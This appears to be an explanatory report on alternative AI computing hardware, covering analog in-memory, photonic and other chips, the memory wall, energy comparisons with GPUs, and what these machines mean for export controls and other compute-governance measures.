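# Alternative computing paradigms and their implications for AI hardware governance

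## What does AI computing need, and what does hardware governance control?

Alternative computing paradigms depart from the digital circuits inside nearly all present-day processors. Some do arithmetic with light or electric currents, some imitate nerve cells, and a few use living tissue or quantum effects. "Compute" is shorthand for the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and compute governance is the attempt to steer AI by controlling or monitoring the hardware that supplies it. Governments built their controls around digital chips made in CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology, and above all around the graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. If AI moved to a different kind of machine, some of those controls might no longer apply.

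How likely such a move is depends on the work an AI chip does, and that work is surprisingly narrow.

### Counting multiply-accumulates

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, which are numbers set by training, and adds up the products. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs needs 2 × 3 = 6 weights. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3. If the weights for the first output are 2, 1 and 1, that output is 2×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 = 7. If the weights for the second output are 1, 3 and 1, that output is 1×1 + 3×2 + 1×3 = 10. For each of the six weights, the layer multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and the whole calculation is a matrix multiplication.

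If the same layer processes four input lists at once, it performs 24 MACs but still has only six weights. In general, multiplying a table of n × p numbers by a table of p × m numbers takes n × p × m MACs on only n × p + p × m numbers, so the arithmetic grows faster than the data. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, gives this as a large part of the reason AI designs rely so heavily on matrix multiplication.

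The same count applies to full-size models. Most of today's language models are transformers, which read and write text in word fragments called tokens. A transformer performs roughly one MAC per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 70 billion MACs per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight and takes twice as many MACs as the forward pass, for a total of three per weight per token. Engineers usually count the multiplication and the addition as two separate floating-point operations (FLOPs), which gives the rule of thumb that training takes 6 × weights × tokens FLOPs. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of the field, reports the same figure. The rule leaves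 out attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. Attention is also matrix multiplication, and in a large model it dominates the training arithmetic only for texts longer than about 64,000 tokens.

AI computing involves very little arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software that AI systems wrote, reports that all other steps account for a negligible share of the arithmetic, though they still take measurable time because they have to fetch data. A machine that only multiplied matrices could therefore do nearly all of AI's arithmetic, but it would still need a conventional processor beside it.

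### The memory wall

Arithmetic is cheap, and getting the numbers to the arithmetic is expensive. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, collect component energies for Nvidia's A100 GPU in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). For a single 16-bit number, their figures work out like this:

| Step on an A100 | Energy | Compared with one MAC |
|---|---|---|
| One MAC | 1.4 pJ | 1 |
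| Read the number from memory next to the arithmetic circuits | 25 pJ | 18 |
| Read it from the chip's shared cache | 75 pJ | 54 |
| Send it to another GPU over a direct link | 128 pJ | 91 |
| Read it from the separate memory chips beside the processor | 210 pJ | 150 |

The separate memory chips in the last row are high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Fetching data takes more time and energy than computing with it, a gap known as the memory wall.

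The energy gap between fetching data and computing with it is widening. For the H100, the A100's successor, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per FLOP and 11.68 pJ per bit read from HBM. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit weight takes about 187 pJ, while the MAC that uses it takes roughly 1 pJ. The ratio is 180, up from 150 for the A100. Both sets of figures go back to measurements by Antepara and colleagues, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

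Smaller transistors greatly reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but they do much less for the wires and memory cells outside the processor. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations of chip manufacturing, while a read from ordinary memory stayed at 1,300 pJ. Shorter numbers widen the gap further. The circuitry for a multiplication grows with the square of the precision, so halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy of multiplying them by a larger factor than the energy of moving them (Lemieux and Overton, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, 2026). By the same paper's 7 nm figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.07 pJ, while fetching 8 bits from an older type of HBM takes about 44 pJ.

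Published figures for memory energy do not all count the same thing. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new chip to run language models, cites 3.44 pJ per bit for recent HBM, less than a third of the H100 figure. Much of the difference is probably due to what each figure includes. Karfakis and colleagues split the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit into 4.6 for the memory itself and 8.5 for overhead on the processor, so quoting only the first part understates the total. Memory is also becoming more efficient, and Samsung's *Decarbonizing Our Value Chain* reports that HBM4, its newest generation, is 40% more power-efficient than the previous one.

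If every MAC needed a fresh read from HBM, arithmetic would account for under 1% of the energy used. Chips avoid this by reusing the data they fetch, as the small layer above did when it used each weight four times for four input lists. The amount of reuse possible depends on the job. An H100 can perform 835 trillion 16-bit FLOPs a second but read only 3.9 trillion bytes a second, so *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the break-even point at about 214 FLOPs per byte. Below that, the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time. Most training work is above the break-even point, as is the first reading of a long prompt. Writing an answer for a single user takes only one FLOP per byte, because each two-byte weight is used for one multiplication and one addition, and this keeps the chip below half a percent of its peak speed. Serving many users together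 lets the chip use each weight it reads for all of them. It does not help with the stored intermediate results of each conversation (the key-value cache), which, as Patel and Singh point out, the chip must reread for every new token regardless of the number of users.

These numbers give a rough upper limit on the energy that any new way of doing arithmetic can save. At the H100's break-even point, the 214 FLOPs take about 111 pJ and the byte they need takes about 93 pJ. A machine with the same memory whose arithmetic used no energy would save a little over half of that total. For a single user's answer, it would save less than 1%. Even the first figure overstates the saving, since it leaves out the on-chip memories and the power that a chip draws when idle. Moyer's *Merging Memory and Compute*, an industry analyst's overview, estimates that conventional designs can spend as much as 90% of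 their energy on AI work moving data.

### Digital accelerators and the firms behind them

GPUs began as graphics chips, which run thousands of simple calculations side by side, while Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips were designed for neural networks from the start. The designs have converged on large blocks of MAC circuits, a little fast memory on the chip, HBM next to it, and fast links to other chips of the same kind. The H100 has 528 of these blocks. In a TPU the block is a systolic array, a grid of typically 128 × 128 MAC circuits that pass numbers from neighbour to neighbour, so that each number fetched is used in many multiplications. According to Jouppi (2025) in *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's TPUs, an ordinary processor spends most of the energy of a matrix multiplication on control circuits and on-chip memory, and the array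 cuts that overhead more than tenfold by reusing each fetched number more than 100 times.

The grid does not speed up reading data from HBM. *How to Think About TPUs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights running on 32 TPUs, which need about 10 milliseconds to read every weight once. That limits any single answer to around 100 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is.

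Accelerators also use numbers with very few bits. Nvidia's 4-bit format, which Lemieux and Overton describe, has only 16 values between −6 and 6, with shared scale factors to extend the range. Neural networks tolerate this low precision well, which is a large part of why people consider imprecise physical devices for AI.

Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still account for roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip designers, make digital alternatives that keep a model's weights in fast memory on the processor itself. This avoids the need for HBM to hold the weights but requires much more silicon for each model.

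A factory, or foundry, makes these chips by printing circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" no longer measure any part of a transistor, but a smaller number still means a denser and more advanced chip. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints with light of a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines.

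Few foundries can use them well. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts Taiwan's TSMC at 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 5.9%, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, at 5.4%. Those shares cover old nodes as well as new ones. TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines, which make the leading AI chips, were fully booked. TSMC does have competitors at the most advanced nodes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did.

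HBM also comes from a small group, with three firms making nearly all of it. SK hynix had 50% of second-quarter HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked vertically, with wires running down through the silicon. It has thousands of data pins, compared with 4 to 16 on a conventional memory chip (*Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that the stacks must sit right against the processor's edge to save time and energy, and space along that edge is scarce.

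Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base, with wiring too fine for a circuit board. The size of the base limits how much HBM one processor can have. TSMC is also the main supplier of advanced packaging.

### The levers of compute governance

A step that so few firms can perform is a chokepoint, because a government with influence over those firms can decide who gets the product. The standard account of how governments might use this position, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), argues that hardware suits regulation because it is physical, countable and made by a concentrated industry. Export controls, the most direct method, bar sales of certain chips, or of the tools for making them, to certain buyers. The United States rates chips for this purpose largely by multiplying their MAC rate by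 the length of the numbers they handle. Training-compute thresholds require developers to report a training run or meet extra duties once it passes a set number of operations. Checks could also be built into the chips, so that a chip gives a cryptographically signed proof of what it is and what software it runs (attestation), or limits how many others it can connect to. Governments could also monitor data centres through a registry of AI chips, reports from cloud providers, or tools that verify the type of work under way without exposing its content. Sastry and colleagues stress that these ideas differ greatly in readiness and that some still need basic research. They also list hardware progress and evasion among the approach's weak points, and recommend that governments periodically revisit the list of controlled technologies.

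### The alternative machines

The candidates differ in the physics they use:

- Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Input voltages drive currents through the cells, which does the multiplying, and the currents add up on a shared wire. In-memory computing also has digital versions, with ordinary logic inside the memory.
- Photonic chips represent numbers as the strength or phase of light. Optical components scale each beam by a weight, and a detector sums the result.
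- Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, usually with units that send brief spikes only when something changes.
- Biological computers consist of living neurons on a bed of electrodes, which stimulate the cells and record their response.
- Superconducting circuits run a few degrees above absolute zero, where current flows without resistance and a switch needs very little energy.
- Reversible chips avoid erasing information, and recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat at each step.
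- Noise-based chips use the random jitter of their own components to draw the random samples that digital chips must calculate.
- Quantum computers hold information in quantum states that can interfere with one another, which for certain problems cuts the number of steps.

These machines differ in how they address the memory wall. In-memory and neuromorphic designs aim to reduce data movement by putting storage and arithmetic together. Photonic computing mainly makes arithmetic more efficient, so the ceiling described above still limits it unless it also changes how weights reach the chip. Superconducting and reversible circuits use less energy per switching step, which helps with everything on the chip but not necessarily with memory outside it.

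The economic question about alternative computing paradigms is whether any of them could make AI substantially cheaper or possible at a larger scale. Patel and Singh are cautious. They rate computing in or near memory as the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall, as a complement to GPUs, and judge photonic and neuromorphic machines not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

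Whether a machine could get round the chokepoints is a separate question from whether it makes economic sense. A photonic chip that needs HBM and a 3 nm digital processor beside it might halve the cost of running a model but leave every export control as strong as before. An analog chip made in an older factory, without EUV or HBM, might be worse than a GPU on every commercial measure and still be useful to a country that cannot buy GPUs, because it would only have to compete with the best chip that country could make or smuggle.

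## Can analog and in-memory chips run AI on less energy?

Analog in-memory chips address the memory wall by doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored. The usual circuit is a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at every crossing.

### How a crossbar multiplies

Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip turns a layer's inputs into voltages and applies one to each row. The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. The currents entering a shared column wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law), so each column sums those products.

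The small layer from the previous section, with inputs 1, 2 and 3, can run on a crossbar. An input of 1 becomes 0.1 volts, and a weight of 1 becomes a conductance of 10 microsiemens (µS). The first output has weights 2, 1 and 1, so its column holds cells of 20, 10 and 10 µS. The three voltages drive 2, 2 and 3 microamps through these cells, and the currents add up to 7 microamps in the column, which represents the correct answer of 7. The second column, with cells of 10, 30 and 10 µS, carries 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 microamps. The crossbar does all six MACs at once without moving any weights. A 512 × 512 crossbar does 262,144 MACs, also in one step.

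A conductance cannot be negative, so a signed weight needs at least two cells. Bridarolli, Zucchelli and colleagues store the positive parts of the weights in one array and the negative parts in another, then subtract the currents (*3-D Vertical Resistive Switching Random Access Memory (3D-VRRAM) With Multilevel Programming*, 2025). Their cells are resistive memory (RRAM), in which a voltage pulse makes a thin oxide layer conduct better or worse. Other designers use phase-change memory, which switches a material between glassy and crystalline states, or flash, which traps electric charge. All three hold their values with the power off.

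Digital in-memory computing puts ordinary logic gates beside the cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. The gates work in zeros and ones, so the answers are exact. On current figures, digital is also more efficient than analog at the arithmetic itself. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM and the memory maker Micron, compares recent designs in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A digital SRAM block from 2026 reaches 62.8 TOPS/W with 8-bit weights. The analog designs in the comparison reach 4.2 to 20.7 TOPS/W with less precise weights.

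SRAM needs much more chip area than flash to store the same number of weights. The digital block holds roughly 140,000 weights per square millimetre, while IBM and Micron's analog flash design holds 4.8 million. A large model does not fit in a few SRAM chips, so a small system must keep reloading weights, and the 62.8 figure excludes the energy this uses. At the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit, loading one 8-bit weight from HBM takes about 93 pJ. The digital block would have to use that weight about 1,400 times before its total energy per MAC fell below that of a 20 TOPS/W analog array that never reloads. The case for analog therefore depends mostly on keeping the whole model stored in the arrays.

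### The cost of reading the answer

A column's current is analog, but the rest of the machine is digital. Every column therefore needs an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at its end, and the inputs need digital-to-analog converters (DACs).

Suppose a column has 256 rows, with 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. Each number runs from 0 to 15, so a product is at most 225 and the sum at most 256 × 225 = 57,600. A 15-bit converter can distinguish only 32,768 levels, so an exact readout needs 16 bits.

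Reading an analog result precisely with an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) takes a lot of energy. Each extra bit halves the gap between neighbouring levels, which roughly doubles the energy in coarse converters. In fine converters, where thermal noise sets the limit, each extra bit roughly quadruples the energy, because halving the noise takes four times as much. A 16-bit reading therefore takes at least a couple of hundred times the energy of an 8-bit one. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, describe an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation it serves.

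One way to avoid high-precision readings is to split the numbers into single bits. If inputs and weights are single bits, a column of 255 rows can sum to at most 255, and an 8-bit converter reads it exactly. A 4-bit by 4-bit multiplication then takes 4 columns and 4 time steps, or 16 readings, and a digital circuit shifts and adds the results. Sixteen 8-bit readings still use far less energy than one 16-bit reading. *A Microprocessor implemented in 65nm CMOS with Configurable and Bit-scalable Accelerator* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a chip built this way at Princeton University. Its designers let up to 2,304 rows share one 8-bit converter and accepted a small rounding error, and the results stayed close to the ideal for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The converter added only 15% to a column's energy, partly because so many cells shared it.

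Designers can also accept less exact results. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so sums rarely come near the maximum. The analog-to-digital converter (ADC) can therefore clip the rare extremes and use its levels for common values. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) studies where to clip. Because the cells are imprecise, adding ADC bits beyond a certain point would only measure their noise. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) varies the ADC's resolution across a language model, using more bits where accuracy depends on them, but reports that the ADC still dominates the analog block's energy use.

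### Noise, drift and wear

Bridarolli and colleagues ran 100 multiplications on 3 × 3 arrays and measured an average error of 7.5%, equivalent to less than 4 bits of precision. Narayanan and colleagues worked at a much larger scale and found errors equivalent to using weights of between 3 and 4 bits.

Neural networks can tolerate the errors of analog memory cells if they are trained to. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) trained image networks to withstand these errors, then moved the weights onto phase-change devices with no appreciable loss of accuracy. They also proposed a correction for drift, the slow change in a cell's conductance after it is written.

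A cloud company can load one file of weights onto ten thousand GPUs and get the same model on each, but no two analog chips have the same flaws. Ulmann and colleagues argue that an analog network needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the particular machine that will run it, and then periodic recalibration as the cells drift. This may be too strict. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, IBM's researchers ran a speech model with 45 million weights on phase-change memory without retraining it for the hardware. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) also aims to avoid retraining. It is unclear how well this works for models a thousand times larger.

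Writing also damages the cells. A flash cell survives roughly 1,000 to 100,000 rewrites, depending on how many levels it stores. This hardly matters for weights, since a chip can write them once and read them billions of times.

### Why attention is awkward

Attention doesn't follow that pattern. For each new token, every layer of a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The layer compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens to give each token a score, then uses the scores to mix the tokens' values. Both steps are matrix multiplications, but the matrices consist of keys and values from the current conversation, and they grow with every token.

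A crossbar can do this only if the chip writes each new key and value into its cells as conductances, as *ROMER* (2026) describes. Accurate analog writing is slow, because the chip must write a cell, read it back and adjust it until it is close enough to the target value. Frequent writing also wears out the cells. If the cells holding this cache were rewritten once a minute, each would be written about 525,000 times a year, several times what even durable flash can withstand. Noise in the stored keys and values is also a problem, and *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) proposes protecting part of the cache from it.

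A simpler option is to compute attention on digital circuits. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (Spoon, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) describes a way that BERT, an early transformer, could match the accuracy of ordinary software with attention computed digitally in as few as 6 bits. Narayanan and colleagues likewise propose storing the fixed weights in flash, which would free conventional memory for the cache. This division moves little arithmetic off the analog arrays, since attention dominates only for very long texts. But the machine still needs a digital processor and fast memory beside the arrays, and it has to reread each user's cache for every token.

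### What the chips have done

The TOPS/W figures for IBM's chips in this table cover only the analog blocks, while the NorthPole figure covers whole servers.

| Machine | Node | Task | Accuracy against ordinary software | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change, 34 arrays (2023) | 14 nm | Speech transcription | 0.9% gap | 20 TOPS/W |
| IBM phase-change, 64 cores (2023) | 14 nm | Sorting small images into 10 classes | 0.86% gap | 9.8 TOPS/W |
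| IBM and Micron flash (2026) | 14 nm logic | The same image task; a harder one with 100 classes | 0.43 points lower; 3.23 points lower | 4.2 TOPS/W |
| Princeton charge-based chip (2018) | 65 nm | The 10-class image task | 92.4% against 92.7% | 105 microjoules per image |
| IBM NorthPole, digital (2025) | 12 nm | Language model with 8 billion weights | 56.8 against 56.4 on 19 benchmarks | About 1 joule per token |

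The phase-change chips are physical hardware that has run neural networks, but they are not complete computers. The 34-array chip has no digital computing cores, so some of the supporting work happened off the chip. The 64-core chip has digital processing on board, and IBM Research reports that it reached 92.81% accuracy on the 10-class image task, which IBM believed at the time was the best for any chip of its kind.

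Capacity was the larger problem. The 34-array chip fits about 66,000 weights into a square millimetre, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,300 of the largest chips a factory can print. At the flash design's density, it would need about 17 chips. IBM and Micron reached that density by bonding a logic chip directly onto a stack of flash memory and using 48 of its layers. Each block reads only one layer at a time, so stacking adds storage without making the chip faster.

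The analog flash design uses about 0.48 pJ per MAC. On the H100, by the figures in the previous section, a 16-bit MAC takes about 1 pJ and fetching its weight takes 187 pJ. For a single user, the analog design therefore appears to use about 400 times less energy per MAC. If the GPU serves 200 users at once, they share each weight fetch, which then takes about 1 pJ per MAC, and the analog advantage shrinks to about fourfold. Counting the energy used by the rest of the analog machine, or letting the GPU use 4-bit weights too, would shrink it further. Analog inference therefore has its largest advantage where few people share a model, as on a laptop or a robot.

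NorthPole applies the same idea with digital circuits. It places 256 small cores on one chip, each with its own memory, for a total of 224 megabytes, and uses no HBM. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) spread an 8-billion-weight language model over 84 NorthPole cards in six servers. The system drew 10.0 kilowatts and generated about 10,300 tokens a second for 28 users, or roughly one joule per token. Each user waited 2.8 milliseconds per token. After cutting the weights to 4 bits, the team needed two weeks of fine-tuning on eight H100s to recover the accuracy shown in the table.

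Energy per token is less impressive than the speed. Six of these servers draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle. The on-chip memory must also hold every user's cache, so doubling conversation length cut the number of users to 14 and halved the output. A 120-billion-weight model would need 440 cards.

EnCharge AI, a company that grew out of the Princeton work, sells technology that makes a different tradeoff. In the Princeton design, each cell multiplies one bit by one bit with ordinary transistors and stores the result as charge on a tiny capacitor. The circuit then connects all the capacitors in a column, and their shared voltage gives the sum. A capacitor's value depends on its shape, which factories control well, so the design avoids much of the variation that affects resistive cells. The design also needs no unusual materials.

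EnCharge AI's EN100 module delivers 200 TOPS at about 8.25 watts, or 24 TOPS/W, according to Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*. The company advertises up to 40 TOPS/W for the processor cores, and its chief executive cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication alone. Memory, control and moving data probably account for most of the gap. The weights of a large model must also stream in from ordinary memory at 68 gigabytes a second. Peddie calculates that this caps a 7-billion-weight model at 10 tokens a second, however efficient the analog part is. For the same reason, according to *IMC-CLINIC*, analog arithmetic helps more while a chip reads a prompt than while it writes the answer. As of November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the EN100, EnCharge had published no language-model benchmark, price or shipment figures.

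*SMART-AIMC* is probably the most encouraging 2026 work on running language models on analog hardware. It reports that analog chips approach the accuracy of digital chips when their converters run at higher resolution, while still using substantially less energy. An earlier demonstration put ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on a 14 nm analog chip. Commercial chips are also still small. Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026) describes a resistive-memory processor that the American company TetraMem has just sent to the factory. It holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, under 1% of a 7-billion-weight model, and has a target efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS/W.

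### Training is harder

Everything above concerns inference, which means running a trained model. Ulmann and colleagues note that inference can account for more than 90% of a widely used model's energy and cost, so a chip that only does inference could still be valuable.

Training is a poor fit for crossbars because it constantly rewrites the weights, and the cells respond unevenly to writes. The backward pass also needs precise values from every layer, so the chip must put analog-to-digital converters between layers, and their energy use again limits the savings. Equilibrium propagation, still a research method, avoids the backward pass. The circuit settles once with its outputs free and once with the outputs nudged towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to how the voltage across its own cell differs between the two.

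Peking University's resistive-memory chip, which made headlines in 2025, does a different job. It solves matrix equations, finding the x for which Ax = b when given a matrix A and a result b. This could help with training, because some advanced training methods need to solve such equations, as do mobile-phone base stations. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (2025), Zuo, Wang and colleagues connect a crossbar to amplifiers in a feedback loop, so that the voltages settle at the solution in about 120 nanoseconds.

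In one test, the first answer was off by about 19%. The system then multiplied that answer by A, using many 3-bit cells to increase precision, and calculated how far the result was from b. It solved again for the error and added the correction. Each cycle added about 3 bits of precision. After ten cycles, the 40 nm hardware had inverted a 16 × 16 matrix to 24-bit precision, comparable to standard 32-bit digital arithmetic. This method works because checking a solution takes only multiplication, which is easier than solving. It gives no similar shortcut for running a language model, because that work is itself multiplication.

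Projecting from measured circuit speeds, Zuo and colleagues expect the chip to reach about 10 times the speed of a single Nvidia H100 core on 128 × 128 matrices, with 3 to 5 times the energy efficiency. The H100 has thousands of these small cores, each of which performs a few billion operations a second. The researchers compare the chip with one core because, they say, a GPU's speed grows in proportion to its number of cores. Headlines said the chip could be 1,000 times faster than the H100, but that figure is also relative to one core, and it assumes faster amplifiers and much larger arrays than the 8 × 8 one they built for the solving step. Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) includes the condition "with future improvements".

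That solver was a circuit board controlled by a personal computer. The Chinese company Anatrix has since put the method on one chip, the AX100, which solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). In the company's tests on two AI models, the method cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92% and 56%. Those percentages cover only the update step, and the article does not give the size of the models.

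## Can chips that compute with light run AI models?

AI data centres already use light to carry data between chips. Photonic computing instead uses light to do arithmetic. Companies and newspapers often use the same words for both.

Optical links are ordinary products. Nvidia uses photonic switches in its Rubin systems (Tom's Hardware, *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors*). Google's mirror-based switches have 136 ports, while a laboratory chip from the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum has 8 (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*). In 2025 the American company Lightmatter, which has also built a photonic processor, announced an optical base layer for chip packages that carries 114 trillion bits a second (Patel and Singh).

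Headlines about optical chips can obscure whether light does the computing or only carries data. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Peking University system that uses light to connect standard electronic chips, which still do the multiplying. Faster links make GPU clusters more useful, but optical chips could replace GPUs only if they did the arithmetic with light.

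### How a mesh of beam splitters multiplies

The amplitude, or height, of a light wave can represent a number. On a photonic chip, light travels along narrow channels called waveguides. Where two waveguides run very close together, half the light in each crosses into the other, forming a beam splitter. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer is two of these splitters in a row, with a small heater on one of the waveguides between them. The heat slightly delays the wave in that waveguide, and the delay determines how the two waves reinforce or cancel each other at the second splitter.

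If the heater delays its wave by 106 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, the first output receives 0.8 of the first input plus 0.6 of the second, and the second output receives 0.6 of the first input minus 0.8 of the second. Inputs of 3 and 4 give outputs of 0.8×3 + 0.6×4 = 4.8 and 0.6×3 − 0.8×4 = −1.4, where the minus sign means the wave is upside down. The device does these four MACs in the time light takes to cross it.

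An interferometer cannot apply every set of four weights, because it neither creates nor destroys light. The energy of a wave is its amplitude squared, and here 3² + 4² and 4.8² + 1.4² both equal 25. Interferometers can therefore rotate or reflect a list of numbers but cannot stretch it. However, any matrix equals a rotation, followed by a separate stretch of each number, followed by another rotation. A photonic chip can use one mesh of interferometers for the first rotation, a column of devices that dim each beam by a set amount for the stretch, and a second mesh for the other rotation. For N inputs and N outputs this takes about N² interferometers, so a 64 × 64 matrix needs about 4,096.

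*Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications* describes an early optical neural network, from 2017, that had 56 interferometers, each with its own heater. The network recognised spoken vowels. One of its inventors, Yichen Shen, founded the photonic computing company Lightelligence the same year.

### Rings, diffraction and metasurfaces

Microrings do the same job in much less space. A microring is a loop of waveguide beside a straight one. It removes light of one colour, whose wavelength fits a whole number of times around the loop, and lets other colours pass. Tuning the ring changes how much of its colour it removes. Each input gets its own colour, each ring applies one weight, and a detector at the end measures the total brightness.

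For the small layer from the first section, the inputs of 1, 2 and 3 become the brightness of three colours of light. The first output has weights of 2, 1 and 1, but a ring can only dim light, so the chip halves them to 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The detector receives 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5, and doubling this gives the correct answer of 7.

Diffractive designs send light through patterned layers, where each point on one layer spreads light over the next. The pattern fixes the weights. According to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by Lightelligence staff, holding these weights takes almost no energy but changing them is difficult, so the machines suit fixed image-processing tasks. The phase-change cells from the previous section can also store optical weights.

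A metasurface is a flat sheet of structures so small that their shape determines how light reflects from it. The American startup Neurophos is developing one whose properties change with an electric field, which would let a chip load new weights.

### What light does badly

Optical parts are far larger than electronic ones. Patrick Bowen, Neurophos's chief executive, told The Register that the light modulators that ordinary chip factories offer are about 2 mm long. Lightmatter's processor has a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors.

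Many of these parts also draw power all the time. In one recent silicon chip, a heater took about 2.2 milliwatts to delay light by half a cycle (*Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System*). A mesh with a million such heaters, each averaging half that power, would use 1.1 kilowatts just to hold its weights. If it multiplied a vector by the full matrix a billion times per second, the heaters would use 1.1 pJ per MAC, about the same as a 16-bit MAC on an H100. Heater power doesn't rise with speed, so running the mesh ten times as fast would cut this energy per MAC to a tenth, while idle time would raise it.

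Lasers and other light sources also use energy. Photons arrive at random, which creates noise, so each extra bit of precision needs about four times as much light, the same scaling as in fine data converters. Most of the light is also lost before it reaches the detectors. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) assume that the light sources in a future Microsoft machine will turn 30% of their electricity into light and that the optics will lose 90% of that light, so only 3% of the electrical energy would reach the detectors as light.

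Temperature affects the results because it changes how fast light travels through the chip. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains that the company had to stabilise each of its million or so photonic elements with dedicated circuits. Lightelligence represents numbers with brightness instead of wave timing, partly because this makes the chip less sensitive to heat.

Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a nonlinear step, such as setting negative numbers to zero, which is mostly still done electronically. Beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, so optics is poorly suited to this step. An MIT chip from 2024 performs it by converting a little of the light into current (MIT News), and a University of Pennsylvania chip performs nonlinear functions in light (Penn Engineering). Kalinin and colleagues point out that purely optical methods typically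 need intense light, which makes them unsuitable for a low-power machine.

There is also no practical optical replacement for computer memory. The numbers start in electronic memory and must pass through data converters to become light and again on the way back, which adds the overhead described in the previous section.

### What companies have built

Three machines described in the journal *Nature* in 2025 are the best evidence of what photonic computing can do at present.

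| Machine | Optical part | Task | Precision | Speed and power | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | Four 128 × 128 cores | Image recognition, BERT, Atari games | 16-bit format with shared scale factors | 65.5 trillion operations a second; 78 W electrical and 1.6 W optical | Accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic |
| Lightelligence PACE | One 64 × 64 core | Optimisation problems | 7.61 bits on average | 3 nanoseconds per multiplication | Commercial GPUs, about 100 times slower |
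| Microsoft analog optical computer | 16 light sources, 256 weights | Small image and curve-fitting tasks, optimisation | 9 bits | About 20 nanoseconds per pass; power projected for a larger machine | GPUs at 4.5 TOPS/W |

Lightmatter's result matters most for AI because its processor ran standard neural networks without retraining. Earlier photonic processors had managed only simple demonstrations, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. On the ten-class image task from the previous section, Lightmatter's processor was 97.8% as accurate as ordinary software.

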